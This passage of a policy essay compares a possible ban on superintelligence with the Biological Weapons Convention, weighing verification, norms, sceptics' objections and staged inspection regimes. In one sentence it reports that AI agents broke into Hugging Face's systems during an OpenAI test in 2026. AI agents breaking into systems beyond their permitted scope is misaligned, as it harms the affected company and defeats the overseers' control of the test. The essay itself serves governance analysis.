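The margin may be larger, because Scher and colleagues set their limits deliberately low. A state that trained one model slightly above the line would break the treaty without coming close to superintelligence. The number of violations a ban can survive therefore depends on how far short of the danger it stops development. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that the technical situation could deteriorate if governments delayed, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so the margin has presumably shrunk.

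The draft treaty also provides for the coalition to respond to a violation with sanctions and, if those fail, with other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. A data centre is a fixed target that the coalition could cut off or sabotage, so a violation would be easier to stop than the Soviet biological weapons program was. But stopping it this way would risk starting a war with a nuclear power.

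The argument about tolerance also rests on the disputed premise that superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe the first time somebody builds it. A single violation defeats a ban only if the technology is that dangerous. If superintelligence is far off, or if its builders could control it, one violation would give the violator a large advantage without endangering everyone. Other countries might resent that but survive it, as they survive cheating on trade. Bans on narrower things, such as a particular military use of AI, should also withstand some violations.

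### What different writers conclude from the biological ban

Most researchers who have compared the BWC with possible AI treaties treat it as a warning. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues studied five international security arrangements and concluded that verification is essential. They write that the BWC "failed to detect" the Soviet program because it relied on states to report on themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes six layers of checks for large-scale AI, mentions the BWC mainly to say that it lacks formal verification and that states have "notoriously violated" it.

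This is right about detection, since a treaty without inspectors can't detect violations. But the treaty may still have restrained states that never cheated, and Wasil and colleagues did not try to estimate what those states would have done without it. Their other cases also show the limits of inspection. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it accepted inspectors, and Russia stopped American nuclear inspections under the New START treaty in 2022. So the history alone supports only the weaker conclusion that a state determined to cheat will probably get away with it for years if nobody checks. That was bad but tolerable for biological weapons. Combined with the argument about how much cheating the world can tolerate, this conclusion makes a strong case for verifying a ban on superintelligence.

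Others doubt that verification is achievable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers the objection that military AI would be even harder to check than biology, because software is intangible, develops quickly and looks much the same in civilian and military use. It concedes that arms control without credible verification may bring only limited security benefits, but argues that this makes the risks more urgent and is no reason to give up.

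Fewer writers on AI than on biological weapons explicitly argue that an unchecked norm is still worth having. Bentley and Guthrie both credit the norm against biological weapons with much of the restraint. Finke comes close to this view when he relies on reputation to hold an AI treaty together. Scher expects that banned research would acquire a significant stigma, and he proposes that world leaders publicly declare secret AI projects a serious offence even when a superior orders them. Such declarations are a way to raise N without inspectors.

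The biological record gives this view some support, but that support applies poorly to AI. If the BWC restrained any governments, they were probably those only moderately tempted by biological weapons. The few organisations that can now do the most advanced AI work are also the most strongly tempted. An unverified norm would therefore mainly restrain countries and companies that could not build a superintelligence anyway.

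The position could change as the technology spreads. Better algorithms and cheaper chips will let many more governments and companies do what only a few can do today, and most of these newcomers may be only moderately tempted to build prohibited systems. A norm that governments established now could influence them later, just as a state could join the BWC when it had no interest in biological weapons and still be bound when its circumstances changed. The norm would help only if the leading developers had not already built what it prohibits.

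Lewis represents the sceptics, who fear that an unchecked treaty would bind only honest governments. He considers calls for agreements on AI premature and suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. He cites talks on conventional weapons, in which he says China was careful to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own. He also thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to set lasting limits.

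This objection is much stronger for AI than it was for biological weapons. When the United States signed the BWC, it gave up weapons it had already decided not to keep, so Soviet cheating did not leave it much worse off than full compliance would have. A country that stopped developing AI would give up economic growth and military strength, and would lose more the longer a rival cheated. It might gain very little time in return, given the estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Those months could be valuable if others used them to prepare, but few governments would give up so much for them.

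For biological risks, Lewis instead proposes that the leaders of China, Russia and the United States make a political commitment not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, although he thinks they are unlikely to do so soon. Such a promise would be as hard to check as the BWC. He apparently accepts an unverified commitment when the forbidden activity has little legitimate value, and the BWC has also worked best under that condition.

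### Signing first and adding inspections later

Supporters of an AI ban could try to establish the principle now and negotiate inspections later. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* outlines such a sequence. A UN scientific panel would define prohibitions that others can verify, states would endorse them, and a resolution or ministerial statement would then open talks on a binding treaty. Scher and colleagues also propose stages, starting with measures to build confidence and make AI development more transparent.

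Nuclear history supports the gradual approach. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Each step gave governments experience with inspectors and made the next step easier to accept.

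The BWC is a counterexample. Its parties signed in 1972, tried to add inspections in the 1990s and failed. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the treaty's 50th year in force, reached in 2025, as a reminder that the norm against biological weapons is strong and that building institutions on it has been difficult.

One likely reason for the difference is that the successful systems Baker describes began with incomplete checks, whereas the BWC had none. Nuclear inspectors already had an agency, a budget and legal powers that governments could extend. Under the BWC, governments would have had to create all of these at once, after a large industry with reasons to object had developed. An AI treaty signed without inspectors would face similar opposition from companies already much larger than the biotechnology firms of 1972. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited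 verification system whose powers governments can expand quickly when they have the political will.

That political will tends to appear after a scare. Baker attributes the major strengthening of nuclear inspections in the 1990s to the discovery that Iraq had nearly built a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The old system repeatedly missed secret facilities, but every program it missed was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. Governments therefore had time to learn from their mistakes, and they might not have that time under a ban on superintelligence.

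AI safety scares have so far produced modest results. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI. Basu describes the White House Accord as the US government's response to a run of safety failures, but the accord left companies largely to police themselves.

Waiting also makes inspection harder. Scher and colleagues warn that AI chips will spread and that governments may build secret data centres once they understand what is at stake, and better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a violator needs. The growth of biotechnology made violations of the BWC somewhat harder to detect over several decades, and violations of an AI treaty could become harder to detect by as much in a few years.

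Weak verification can also do harm. Baker argues that it gives states less to fear from cheating and more reason to cheat first, because they expect others to cheat. This assumes that states distrust one another and that each would lose badly if it alone complied. In 1972 the United States distrusted the Soviet Union but would not have lost badly by complying alone. Under an AI ban, both assumptions would probably hold for the United States and China.

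Signing first is therefore reasonable only if the first agreement gives someone the right to inspect. The initial arrangements could be modest, such as a register of large data centres, a small technical staff and a procedure for visiting a suspect site. The outside evaluators that companies have accepted under the White House Accord might provide a starting point inside the United States, although a rival government would be unlikely to trust evaluators working under a voluntary pact as inspectors.

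A time limit might also help. The BWC has no end date, so its parties kept the ban whether or not they agreed on inspections, and those who disliked inspections lost nothing by blocking them. Finke recommends that an AI agreement begin with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for allowing development to resume. Governments could also use a time limit to secure verification, by letting the ban lapse unless they had agreed on inspections by a certain date. States that valued the ban would then have a reason to accept inspectors. But states that wanted to end it would have a reason to refuse, and Finke warns that developers who expected a ban to expire would spend the time preparing to race.
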